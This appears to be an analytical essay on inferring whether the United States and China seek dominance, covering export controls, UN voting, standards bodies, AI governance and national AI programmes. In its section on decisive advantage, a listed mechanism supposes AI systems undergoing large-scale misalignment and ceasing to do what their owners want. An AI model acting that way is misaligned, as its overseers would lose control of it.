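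In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg (2026) took a more relaxed view of dependence on the United States. He argued that countries waste money when each builds its own computers and models, and that they would do better to contribute what they are good at and build on technology that partners already have. He pointed out that the United States itself bought 5G equipment from allies. The economic argument is respectable, but he also predicted that American companies would hold "the commanding heights of the global economy". He published the essay on 23 June, while foreigners were still locked out of Anthropic's newest models, and the European Commission's signature followed two days later. Any government that takes his advice accepts the risk that Washington will lock foreigners out again.

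The way the United States treats reluctant partners will be better evidence of its aims than the voluntary declaration. Senators have proposed laws to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Such a law would carry out what the AI Action Plan proposed, and it would be much stronger evidence of hegemony. Washington has committed little money to the group so far. The State Department announced in March that it intended to provide $250 million, but Bureaucracy Times found no record of how much had been approved or spent.

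### China's rare-earth licences

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths, citing national security and its duty to prevent the spread of weapons. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in magnets for missiles, electric cars and wind turbines. The licences applied to buyers in every country. China could have exempted car factories if its only target was missiles, but it did not, and within weeks car makers in Europe and the United States had halted some production lines.

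That October China added five more elements to its export controls and claimed the right to license foreign products that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Officials would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips and for AI with military potential. The commerce ministry again cited national security. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called the rules a power grab over the world's supply chains. Washington had long applied the same kind of rule to chips, so an analyst who treats China's rules as evidence of a bid for control has to treat the American ones the same way.

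After Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, China suspended the October rules for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension, but only to 10 January 2027, while the two sides negotiated a broader trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). The April licences remain in force. The short extension lets China keep threatening to reimpose the October rules, which would be useful whether it wanted to defend itself or extract concessions.

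A single export notice can serve both security and bargaining. One that China issued in December 2024 banned exports of items with possible military uses to American military users, and generally banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons, to anyone in the United States. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China has suspended the general ban until 27 January 2027 but kept the military one. Beijing did not trade away the military ban, so it looks like a real security measure, while the general ban looks like a bargaining tool.

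The harshest evidence comes from China's treatment of Japan. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which might allow Japanese forces to act. China demanded a retraction. In January 2026, citing her remarks, it banned exports of items with military uses to Japan's armed forces and to anyone who would strengthen them, and warned other countries not to pass such goods on. China was using trade to punish a political statement and telling other countries whom they could supply. A state seeking security might also have stopped supplying Japan's forces, since the statement was about fighting China, but it would have had less reason to demand a retraction.

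Price has had little effect on any of these measures. China relaxed its controls in return for political agreements with Washington, so commerce is the least convincing of the three motives here.

### China's drive for self-sufficiency

China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014 and published targets for making its own chips in 2015. The effort therefore began before the American controls of 2022, although the United States had blocked some sales to Chinese supercomputing centres before then. In 2024 China added 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. In 2025 its regulators told leading Chinese technology companies to stop buying one Nvidia chip that Washington allowed them to have.

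A government that wanted only computing power would have let companies buy foreign chips. A government might accept worse chips for a few years to build up its own suppliers, either because it feared another cut-off or because it planned a war and expected sanctions. Self-sufficiency makes a country harder to coerce whatever its aims, so pursuing it has a likelihood ratio close to one and is little evidence of whether the country seeks territory or dominance.

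A better sign is whether China also tries to make others depend on it. In April 2020 Xi told a party economic commission that China should tighten the world's dependence on its supply chains, so that it could deter foreigners from cutting it off. Qiushi later published the speech, which makes it an authoritative text. Xi's stated reason was defensive, but China could also use that dependence to coerce other countries. Sullivan's demand for the largest possible lead could likewise serve defense or attack.

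### Why retaliation muddies the evidence

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Tightens chip controls | Bans gallium and other exports the next day |
| April 2025 | Announces worldwide tariffs | Requires licences for seven rare earths two days later |
| Autumn 2025 | Extends its blacklist to companies that listed firms own by half or more | Extends rare-earth controls to foreign products ten days later |
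| November 2025 | Suspends the blacklist extension for a year | Suspends its October controls for a year |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote use of chips | Threatens countermeasures, then extends the suspension on gallium |

China moved second in the first three rows, which makes its conduct harder to interpret, because almost any state that can retaliate will do so, whether it is frightened or ambitious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 percent of expansionist states would restrict a vital mineral without provocation, compared with 5 percent of other states. The likelihood ratio is 6, so a restriction raises a 20 percent chance that the state is expansionist to 60 percent. If the state has just suffered new restrictions, the figures might be 90 and 75 percent. The ratio is then only 1.2, and the chance rises to 23 percent. The ratio will be smaller whenever provocation makes both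 kinds of state likely to act.

By the same logic, the American moves are better evidence of American aims than the Chinese replies are of Chinese aims. This holds only if the table starts at the right date. An American official could start it with China's chip subsidies of 2014, or with 2010, when Japanese buyers reported that Chinese rare-earth shipments had stopped during a dispute over a fishing boat. A Chinese official could start it with American technology controls during the Cold War. An analyst should therefore check whether the conclusion still holds with a different starting date.

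The size and targets of retaliation are still some evidence of a state's aims. The 2025 extension of the US blacklist, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put on hold, mainly affected companies linked to firms already on the list. China's retaliation affected manufacturers worldwide, including many in countries that had done nothing to China. It was too detailed for officials to have drafted in ten days, so China had evidently prepared it beforehand and waited for an occasion. A careful security seeker might do the same, but including bystanders is harder to explain as self-defence.

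After the American rule of November 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington insisted on going its own way (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A week later, it instead extended its suspension of restrictions on gallium. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) describes this as an effort to avoid escalation after that month's summit between Trump and Xi. Since states usually retaliate, holding off is more informative than retaliation. This restraint is evidence against reckless ambition, but a patient state that needed a few more years to build its own chips would also have held off.

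## Reading conduct in international institutions and standards bodies

Governments impose export controls on their own, but they make most international rules together, in bodies where they vote, sign treaties and propose technical standards. Hegemony means setting the rules that others follow, so a state's conduct in these bodies should be fairly direct evidence of it. Analysts use this conduct to judge whether a state accepts the international order, wants to reform it or is undermining it. Much of the record is public, so they can apply the same measures to China and the United States.

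### Votes at the United Nations

The simplest measure is how often two states vote the same way in the UN General Assembly, where every member has one vote. But this figure changes with the agenda. Suppose two states agree on six of ten resolutions. The next year the same ten come up again, along with ten more about a war, and the two states disagree on all the new ones. Their agreement falls from 60 percent to 30 percent, although neither has changed its position.

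Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, built a model to deal with this. It places every state on a line by its attitude to the US-led liberal order. For each resolution, the model estimates the points on the line where states switch from voting yes to abstaining, and from abstaining to voting no. The Assembly votes on many of the same texts year after year, and the model keeps the switching points of a repeated text fixed, so if a state changes its vote on that text, the model treats the state as having moved.

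Voeten checked the repeated texts for 2025 and published the result on the political science site Good Authority. The United States switched its vote on 12 of them, more than in any earlier year, compared with four in 2018. Most countries' votes barely changed. In February 2025 the United States broke with a majority it had once led on Ukraine and joined Russia in voting against a European-backed resolution that blamed Moscow for the invasion, as Fortune (2025) reported, while China abstained.

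Changes like these make the line harder to interpret, because a state's distance from the United States no longer closely matches its distance from the liberal order. The United States has long been near one end of the line, so an American vote against a text that most democracies support can push it further towards that end, as if it had become more attached to that order.

Recorded votes also leave out much of what states agree on. The Assembly normally votes on about 90 resolutions a year and passes many more by consensus, according to IGCC, a research institute at the University of California. News Arena India, citing a Japanese broadcaster, counts 187 resolutions passed by a vote in 2025, of which the United States opposed 170. Some of these were minor. VOA (2025) reported that one created an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence, and that the United States objected because it reaffirmed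 the UN's development goals for 2030. Assembly resolutions bind almost nobody, so a state risks little by voting against one, and the vote is fairly weak evidence of its intentions.

### Treaties, rulings and posts

The treaties a state has ratified show which rules it has formally accepted, but not which ones it obeys. China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996 and later rejected the South China Sea ruling made under it. The United States never ratified the convention but follows most of its rules on navigation. Ratification can also require very little of a state. China joined the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the United States didn't, but the protocol set no emissions limits for China.

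Withdrawal is usually more informative, because a state that leaves gives up influence it already had. Since January 2025 the United States has left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and in January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies and agreements. These moves are good evidence that the administration dislikes many existing rules, but they don't do much to show that it wants to rule others, since a government that wanted to retreat from world affairs would leave too.

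Compliance with rulings seems a stricter test. According to written evidence published by the UK Parliament, the United States and the European Union have broken World Trade Organization rules more often and more seriously than China has. But a count of lost cases depends on who sues and what the rules cover. WTO rules deal poorly with some of the ways China supports its companies, so China can hurt foreign competitors without losing a case. A state can also disable the court. The United States blocked new judges for the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, it could no longer hear cases, so a government that loses a case can now file an appeal that nobody will decide.

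Analysts also count how many international organisations each country's citizens run. In 2020 Chinese citizens headed four of the UN's 15 specialised agencies, which alarmed officials in Washington. By 2026 only the Food and Agriculture Organization still had a Chinese head, and an American led the International Telecommunication Union. Such posts give a country influence over staff and agendas, but their holders answer to all the members. Counting UN agencies also misses other privileges, such as the custom that an American runs the World Bank.

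### Johnston's tests of China

Alastair Iain Johnston, a China specialist at Harvard, combined several of these measures in Johnston (2003), in *Is China a Status Quo Power?* He asked five questions about a state, in rough order of how serious a challenge each would reveal:

1. Does it stay out of the institutions that regulate international life?
2. Does it join them but break their rules?
3. Does it obey the rules for now but try to change them in ways that defeat their purpose?
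4. Do its leaders want a radical redistribution of power?
5. Do they act to bring that about, with military force as a main tool?

Johnston found that China had gone from near isolation in the 1960s to belonging to more international organisations than its level of development would predict. Its compliance had improved in trade and arms control but remained weak on human rights. He found little sign that China was making a determined effort to overturn American power, though Taiwan was the main source of doubt. He concluded that China was hard to describe as clearly revisionist.

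The result was reasonable for 2003, but as Yoder points out, even a China with hostile aims would have cooperated in those years. An article republished by Almendron adds that membership gives a state resources it can later use to change the international order.

Johnston later questioned the idea of a single order. *China in a World of Orders* (Johnston 2019) separates the rules into fields such as military affairs, trade, the environment, human rights and information. China strongly supports the rules on sovereignty, gives little support to those on political rights and the free flow of information, and is somewhere in between on others. Calling China "revisionist" overall hides these differences, and so would an average score. For AI, this approach means asking separately about safety, surveillance, military use and trade in chips.

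In *Discerning states' revisionist and status-quo orientations*, Chan, Hu and He (2019) compared the policy statements, institutional memberships and UN votes of China and the United States. They found that a rising power need not be revisionist and that a leading power does not always defend the international order. The study came out six years before the United States made a record number of vote switches.

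### Where leaders travel

Leaders have limited time for foreign trips, so where they go may reveal priorities that their speeches conceal. Kastner and Saunders (2012), in *Is China a Status Quo or Revisionist State?*, collected data on the foreign visits of China's top leaders from 1998 to 2008 and examined which features of a country made a visit more likely. They expected leaders of a revisionist China to favour other rising powers and "rogue" states outside the Western-led order, which might help China challenge that order. If China were a status quo state, its leaders would focus more on established powers and American allies.

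The travel fitted the status quo pattern better, with one exception. PoliSciData's *China’s Leadership Tours Point More to Status Quo Than Global Revisionism* notes that Chinese leaders were willing to visit some of the rogue states. Kastner and Saunders added up the visits to each country over the whole period, so their results cannot show whether China was changing.

Newer figures come from the Asia Society Policy Institute's *Xi Travels Less but the World Is Coming to Beijing*. Xi made 100 foreign visits from 2013 to 2019 and 26 from 2020 to 2025. Western Europe's share of visits fell from 18 percent to about 8, and Russia's rose from 8 percent to about 12. This is a shift towards the revisionist pattern, but the later Russian share consists of three trips, one of them for a summit of the BRICS group. Summits also distort the measure more generally. From 2003 to 2019, the Chinese president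 made a state visit to every foreign country that chaired the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security group, regardless of what else was happening between the two countries.

Counting leaders' visits works badly as a measure for the United States. Almost two-fifths of American presidents' visits from 2013 to 2025 were to western Europe, which would suggest that the country firmly supports the status quo. Yet this period includes Trump's first demands for Greenland and his first withdrawal from the Paris agreement. A leader can visit allies to reassure them or to pressure them, and a count of visits doesn't distinguish the two.

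### Founding new bodies

Creating an organisation takes money and years of diplomacy, so it should reveal more about a state's aims than a vote does. Stephen and Scherzinger (2026), in *Is China Building a Rival International Order and How Would We Know?*, identified 93 international bodies that China helped found between 1990 and 2024. China was the sole sponsor of 16, played a leading role in 27 and was an ordinary founding member of the other 50. They then set out six features that a rival global order would have.

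| Feature of a rival order | What they found |
|---|---|
| Covers security, trade and finance | Yes, although many of the bodies deal with narrow technical matters |
| Has members from around the world | Mostly not, apart from the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) |
| Leaves out the United States | Increasingly; the two countries founded 22 bodies together, the last in 2012 |
| Bypasses US-led institutions | Partly, in development lending and Eurasian security |
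| Consists mainly of autocracies | Mixed, since China's neighbours include many autocracies |
| Gives China special privileges | Rarely; among treaty-based bodies, only the AIIB gives it extra voting power |

They conclude that China has built a rival regional order that is slowly spreading, but not a rival global one.

The third feature is weaker evidence than it looks. China invited the United States to join the AIIB, and Washington declined and lobbied against the bank, so the United States is absent partly by its own choice. The fourth also has an innocent explanation. China has long complained that it has too few votes in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and a state that wanted only a fairer share of votes might found its own bank after failing to get it.

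Some new international bodies support the existing order. After the United States disabled the WTO's appeals body, China, the European Union and other members set up a temporary system to hear appeals among themselves and keep enforcing the existing trade rules. A simple checklist would wrongly count this system towards a rival order, because it does not include the United States and bypasses a broken institution.

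### Technical standards

A technical standard is a specification that lets equipment from different makers work together. Companies whose designs are included in a standard can collect patent royalties, and their rivals have to adapt. Analysts measure influence by counting proposals, accepted proposals and committee posts. The raw number of proposals is the least reliable of these measures, because engineers can split one idea into many proposals, and some Chinese local governments have paid companies bonuses for their work on standards.

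The content of a proposal is more useful evidence. In 2019 Huawei and other Chinese participants proposed that the ITU develop "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocols that they said future applications would need. Western governments and engineers objected that it would make state control easier and that other engineering groups already did this work. The ITU did not adopt it. Chinese companies also proposed ITU standards for facial recognition, which matter because some developing countries turn ITU standards into national policy. Such proposals are evidence that China wants rules more favorable to state control, but a company that sells surveillance cameras would also have a commercial reason to make them.

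The United States has sometimes reduced its own influence. After it blacklisted Huawei in 2019, American engineers held back in standards meetings that Huawei attended because they feared breaking export law. The Commerce Department changed the rule in 2020 so they could take part.

The main formal committee on AI standards is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. An American institute runs its secretariat, and its first chairman worked for Huawei, so counting posts by country or by employer would give different answers. Neither count would include the standards that companies set through the market. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, for example, which connects AI models to outside tools, spread across the industry after its release in 2024 because developers found it useful. The United States can therefore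 have great influence over AI standards even while its diplomats do little in the International Telecommunication Union.

### Rules for AI

In July 2025 the United States and China published competing AI plans three days apart. The American AI Action Plan criticized international bodies for promoting burdensome regulation and said that Chinese companies had tried to shape surveillance standards through them. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan called for common standards, help for poorer countries, and AI rules made mainly through the UN. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the conference where it released its plan.

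| Date | Event | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | First General Assembly resolution on AI, by consensus | Drafted it | Co-sponsored it |
| July 2024 | Resolution on AI capacity in poorer countries, by consensus | Co-sponsored it | Drafted it |
| February 2025 | Declaration of the Paris AI summit | Refused to sign | Signed |
| August 2025 | Assembly creates a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI | Let it pass without a vote | Supported it |
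| February 2026 | Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members, 117 votes to 2 | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| July 2026 | 29 states found WAICO | Stayed out | Founder and host |

The United States drafted a UN resolution and then, after an election, opposed a UN panel, while China's position hardly changed over these two years.

The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which describes the organisation as a push to shape technology rules outside the UN system. The founding agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua's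 *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative.

WAICO has a wider membership than most of the China-led bodies on Stephen and Scherzinger's list, and it includes large democracies but not the United States. Founding a separate body in Shanghai would be odd if China wanted only UN-led rules, though the UN is slow and China can offer members practical help more easily through its own organisation. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. If 70 percent of states hoping to replace the existing rules would found such a body, compared with 50 percent of states that wanted only a larger voice, the likelihood ratio would be 1.4. That would raise a 20 percent chance that China hopes to replace the rules to about 26 percent. Special voting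 rights for China, or standards that members had to accept in return for Chinese technology, would be much stronger evidence.

A November 2026 vote shows how hard it is to interpret a single result. The UN General Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the EU objected (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, which excluded military uses (Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026)). It supported the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue (RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026)). European governments had voted for that panel's members in February, so they were probably objecting to the sponsor or the wording rather than to any UN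 role in AI. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

A British proposal could become a better test. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both rivals, to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. So far it is only a plan. Either government could agree that humans should stay in control without giving up much, and in 2024 Joe Biden and Xi already agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Accepting outside checks on their best systems would mean giving up more, so it would be a stronger signal of their intentions.

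### A larger voice or different rules

China's conduct can be read as a gradual replacement of US-led rules. Its own network of institutions keeps growing, and Termine and Natalizia, in *China may be challenging the US-led international order*, call its approach "incremental" revisionism, which uses moderate means to change the order. China's conduct can also be read as an attempt to gain a larger voice within the order. Stanford FSI's *Problems with Revisionism* describes the work of Stanford's Oriana Skylar Mastro, who separates the results a state wants from the methods it uses. She thinks China wants different results from international institutions but pursues them by accepted methods.

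Mastro's distinction fits the record on AI well. China has worked through UN votes, standards committees and a voluntary treaty, all ordinary diplomacy. Like the United States, it favours forums where it expects to win. China prefers the UN, where every state has one vote and it has many friends among developing countries, while Washington prefers small groups in which its allies are the majority. Worldwide, the evidence supports the "larger voice" reading somewhat better. In Asia, where China leads more of the institutions, gradual replacement is more plausible. The two readings will be easier to tell apart when a UN body decides something important against China, since a state that wanted only a voice would usually accept some defeats.

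American officials say they are restoring the international order's original purpose. In December 2025 they told the UN General Assembly that the United States was "not walking away from the multilateral system" but wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security (reprinted in Human Rights Voices, *U.S. Explanations of Positions on UNGA 80 Third Committee Resolutions*, 2025). The Elcano Royal Institute's *Power politics and the fear factor* disagrees, dating the end of the liberal order to the American vote on Ukraine in February 2025.

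The official explanation covers the votes on development goals and international days fairly well, since a government can sincerely think the UN does too much. It doesn't explain the vote on Ukraine, which was about peace and security, or why the United States disabled a trade court it had helped to create. Washington is therefore revising the international order, and it looks at least reformist in the typology of Cooley and his co-authors. Whether it also seeks dominance depends on what it does outside these bodies. A country that was only retreating would leave the institutions that bind it and also stop making rules for other countries. The United States has rejected international governance of AI while extending its own chip rules to data centres abroad.

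## Reading national AI programmes

Export rules and UN votes show how a government treats other countries today. Its AI programme may show how it plans to use a large lead if it gets one. But programmes are hard to interpret because training a model to design medicines takes much the same chips and methods as training one to plan air strikes.

### Four signs of a bid for dominance

A state that hoped to dominate others through AI would probably take control of the most advanced work and keep it secret. It would put offensive uses first and try to stop everyone else, including its allies, from getting the technology. Each of these steps also has a more ordinary explanation.

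| Sign | Ordinary explanation | What helps to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| State control of the leading laboratories | Fear of theft, accidents or misuse | Whether officials choose what the laboratories build or only check it |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets, or defences that an enemy could get around if it understood them | Whether allies and legislators learn what outsiders don't |
| Priority for offensive uses | Deterrence | Whether the systems have much use in defence |
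| Denial of the technology to everyone else | Keeping it from one enemy | Whether friendly countries can buy it or build their own |

A state with all four features deserves more suspicion than a state with one, but a state can also develop all four out of fear. The American atomic bomb programme of the 1940s had all four, and it began because scientists warned that Germany might build a bomb first.

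### What the two governments pay for

In the United States, companies pay for most frontier work. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones, for the 2026 budget year. In July 2025 it also gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a small sum for companies of that size. These figures count different things, but the gap is so wide that commerce explains the scale of the American effort much better than any military plan.

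Policy mostly supports the same conclusion. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Trump chose a looser arrangement. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he and the heads of leading AI companies agreed a voluntary accord that includes independent audits, and that he plans a ten-member board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A government that saw the laboratories as tools of conquest would be unlikely to leave their owners so much control.

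China's published defence budget doesn't show how much goes to AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined purchasing records from 2020 and estimated that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about as much as the American forces. Many contracts were for drones and other autonomous vehicles, and others for sifting intelligence or predicting when equipment would break down. The estimate is old and leaves out secret contracts. On the civilian side, in January 2025 the central government set up a fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) for AI companies.

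It is hard to infer a state's aims from this spending, since a drone that can help invade an island can also help defend one. Low military spending isn't very reassuring either, because an army can buy or seize a civilian model later.

The two countries differ more over denying others access to AI. Washington keeps its best chips from China but sells them to friendly countries, which fits fear of China better than a plan for monopoly. However, it also briefly cut all foreigners off from two Anthropic models. Leading Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run them. This is the opposite of denial, but it is also a common way for a company in second place to win users, and Beijing could order the companies to stop.

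### China's stress on adoption

Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers do not aim at AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). He said they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology, much as earlier governments used electricity. Official targets support his account. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for the newest smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027, and it listed fields such as science, industry and public services.

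*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more cautious. It describes China's approach to AGI as "a messy and still-developing mix" in which AGI is becoming a higher priority. China's AI community doesn't organise around AGI as Silicon Valley does, and CNAS thinks it may never.

If Chan is right, China is probably not racing for a decisive advantage, but its aims could still be ambitious. CNAS argues that a state with AGI would still have to apply it at a reasonable cost before it gained wealth or influence. On that view, a country becomes powerful by putting AI into factories, ports and army units, so China might choose adoption whether it wanted hegemony or growth. The emphasis on adoption could also be temporary. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that Beijing might let the Americans make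 the breakthrough and then try to put it to use faster than they do. In that case, China would look uninterested in AGI until shortly before it copied the breakthrough.

### Why companies' aims are weak evidence

The best-known counter-evidence to Chan comes from companies. In 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology groups, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal, and American executives have talked like this for years. But an executive who has to raise billions has good reason to promise a revolution whether the government wants to rule its neighbours or be left alone, so these statements are almost no evidence of which it wants.

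A company's decisions can also differ from its government's policy. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew a contract under Project Maven, in which its software helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, so an observer who inferred American military policy from Google's decision would have been wrong.

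However, ideas can pass from laboratories to officials. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a report tracing the work behind the 2022 chip controls to a few individuals, one of whom had researched existential risk at Oxford. It adds that leading members of the Biden administration grew more worried about AGI after ChatGPT appeared. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an early concern about AI misuse in general shifted to China in particular in 2021 and 2022. Once officials fund an idea or give it legal force, it becomes evidence about the state, wherever it came from. Here the idea was largely a fear of what China might do with AGI, so it supports the security explanation at least as well as the expansionist one.

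Foreign observers often ignore the distinction between a company's AI abilities and its government's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best players of the board game Go. DeepMind is a London company owned by Google, and the analysts treated its abilities as an extension of American state power. They had some reason to, since a government can buy what its companies build. Chinese law gives Beijing at least as strong a claim on Chinese companies as Washington has on American ones.

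### Could AI give one state a decisive advantage?

How alarming a national programme looks depends on what the winner could do. The case for a decisive strategic advantage needs four claims to be true:

1. AI takes over enough AI research for a small lead to grow into a large one.
2. The leader turns better AI into better weapons, cyberattacks, defences or influence campaigns.
3. These reduce the harm from retaliation to a level that its leaders would accept.
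4. Rivals cannot catch up or find a counter.

If each of the four claims had a 60 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 13 percent. That would be a very high risk to a country's survival, even though it is a low probability for a forecast.

CNAS concentrates on the second claim. It identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

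- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which the systems stop doing what their owners want
- the political effects that follow, such as weaker social cohesion

The last two could easily weaken the leader. CNAS concludes that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance and that a state may sometimes fail to turn AGI into dominance.

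In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon, whose work on costly signals underlies much of this field, disputes the third claim. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To escape that threat, an AI power would need either a first strike that destroyed the enemy's whole arsenal or an almost perfect defence.

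Fearon thinks neither a disarming first strike nor a perfect missile shield is likely. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them realistically. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its moves by tossing a coin, which no computer could predict. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb hidden in a drug shipment, and Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids missile defences.

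He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy, yet the United States doesn't dare to invade it.

This is a strong argument about the survival of nuclear-armed states, but dominance is a broader question. Fearon allows that AI could help a state take land from a country without nuclear weapons, or land that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so an AI leader could dictate terms to Vietnam or Peru without conquering China or the United States. Fearon also assumes that defenders will have time to respond, which a very fast advance might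 not give them. He answers that a new design still has to pass through factories, training and military bureaucracy before it threatens anybody.

Even a mistaken belief in such an advantage could be dangerous. In a chapter of the same collection, Mueller warns that a government may attack data centres, sabotage chip plants or kill researchers if it expects a rival to gain such an advantage.

### When fear alone produces a race

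Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, models the contest between the United States and China as a game. The study starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. The numbers below are invented, and each cell gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

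| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 from sabotage and 3 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 from sabotage and 0 from cooperation. Sabotage is better for the United States either way, and China faces the same choice, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising because repetition usually encourages cooperation by letting players punish cheating. It makes more sense if one side could win so completely that there would be no next round.

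Root's last version adds shared dangers, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology to others. Suppose the risks from any sabotage lower each side's payoff by 2. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now brings 2, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Sabotaging a hostile rival brings −1, which is still better than the −2 from cooperating with it. Each side will cooperate if it expects the other to, so a shared danger makes agreement possible but doesn't guarantee it.

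Neither player in this game wants to conquer anyone, yet both start with sabotage. Hacking, theft and talk of a race are therefore weak evidence of ambition. An attack on a rival's laboratories by a state already far ahead and in little danger would be stronger evidence. Mueller points out that a state might launch such an attack to preserve its lead.

The Trump administration's attitude to talks also has more than one possible explanation. The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI, but in October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). A government would refuse if it wanted to keep a monopoly, but also if it expected to give away secrets and get nothing back.

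Contributors to the 2025 collection disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other has, so a quick and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage answers that speed already makes companies cut corners on safety and security. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that openness is difficult in any case, because military and civilian AI look so alike that inspectors would have to see a country's commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that would make military systems recognisable, for example by running them on distinct hardware. A state that joined and accepted checks would give outsiders better evidence about its plans than any spending figure can.

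### Whether a leader could prove its restraint

Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do if it were about to gain a decisive advantage and did not want to frighten others into attacking first. They define "trampling" as using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as deciding not to. They write about the United States because it leads in AI, but most of their reasoning can also be applied to China.

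Two problems make restraint hard to prove. The *power shift problem* is that a state sends its signals while others can still punish it, and a penalty that looks heavy now may look trivial once AI has made the state far richer. The *type shift problem* is that a state's aims can change. An election may bring in new leaders, or the same leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach, so even an honest promise may no longer hold by the time the state could dominate others.

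Patell and Guest sort costly signals into four kinds. Two are Fearon's sunk costs, which the state bears up front, and tied hands, which harm it only if it breaks its word. The others are installment costs, which the state bears later whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a base abroad, and reducible costs, which it bears now and recovers if it keeps its word.

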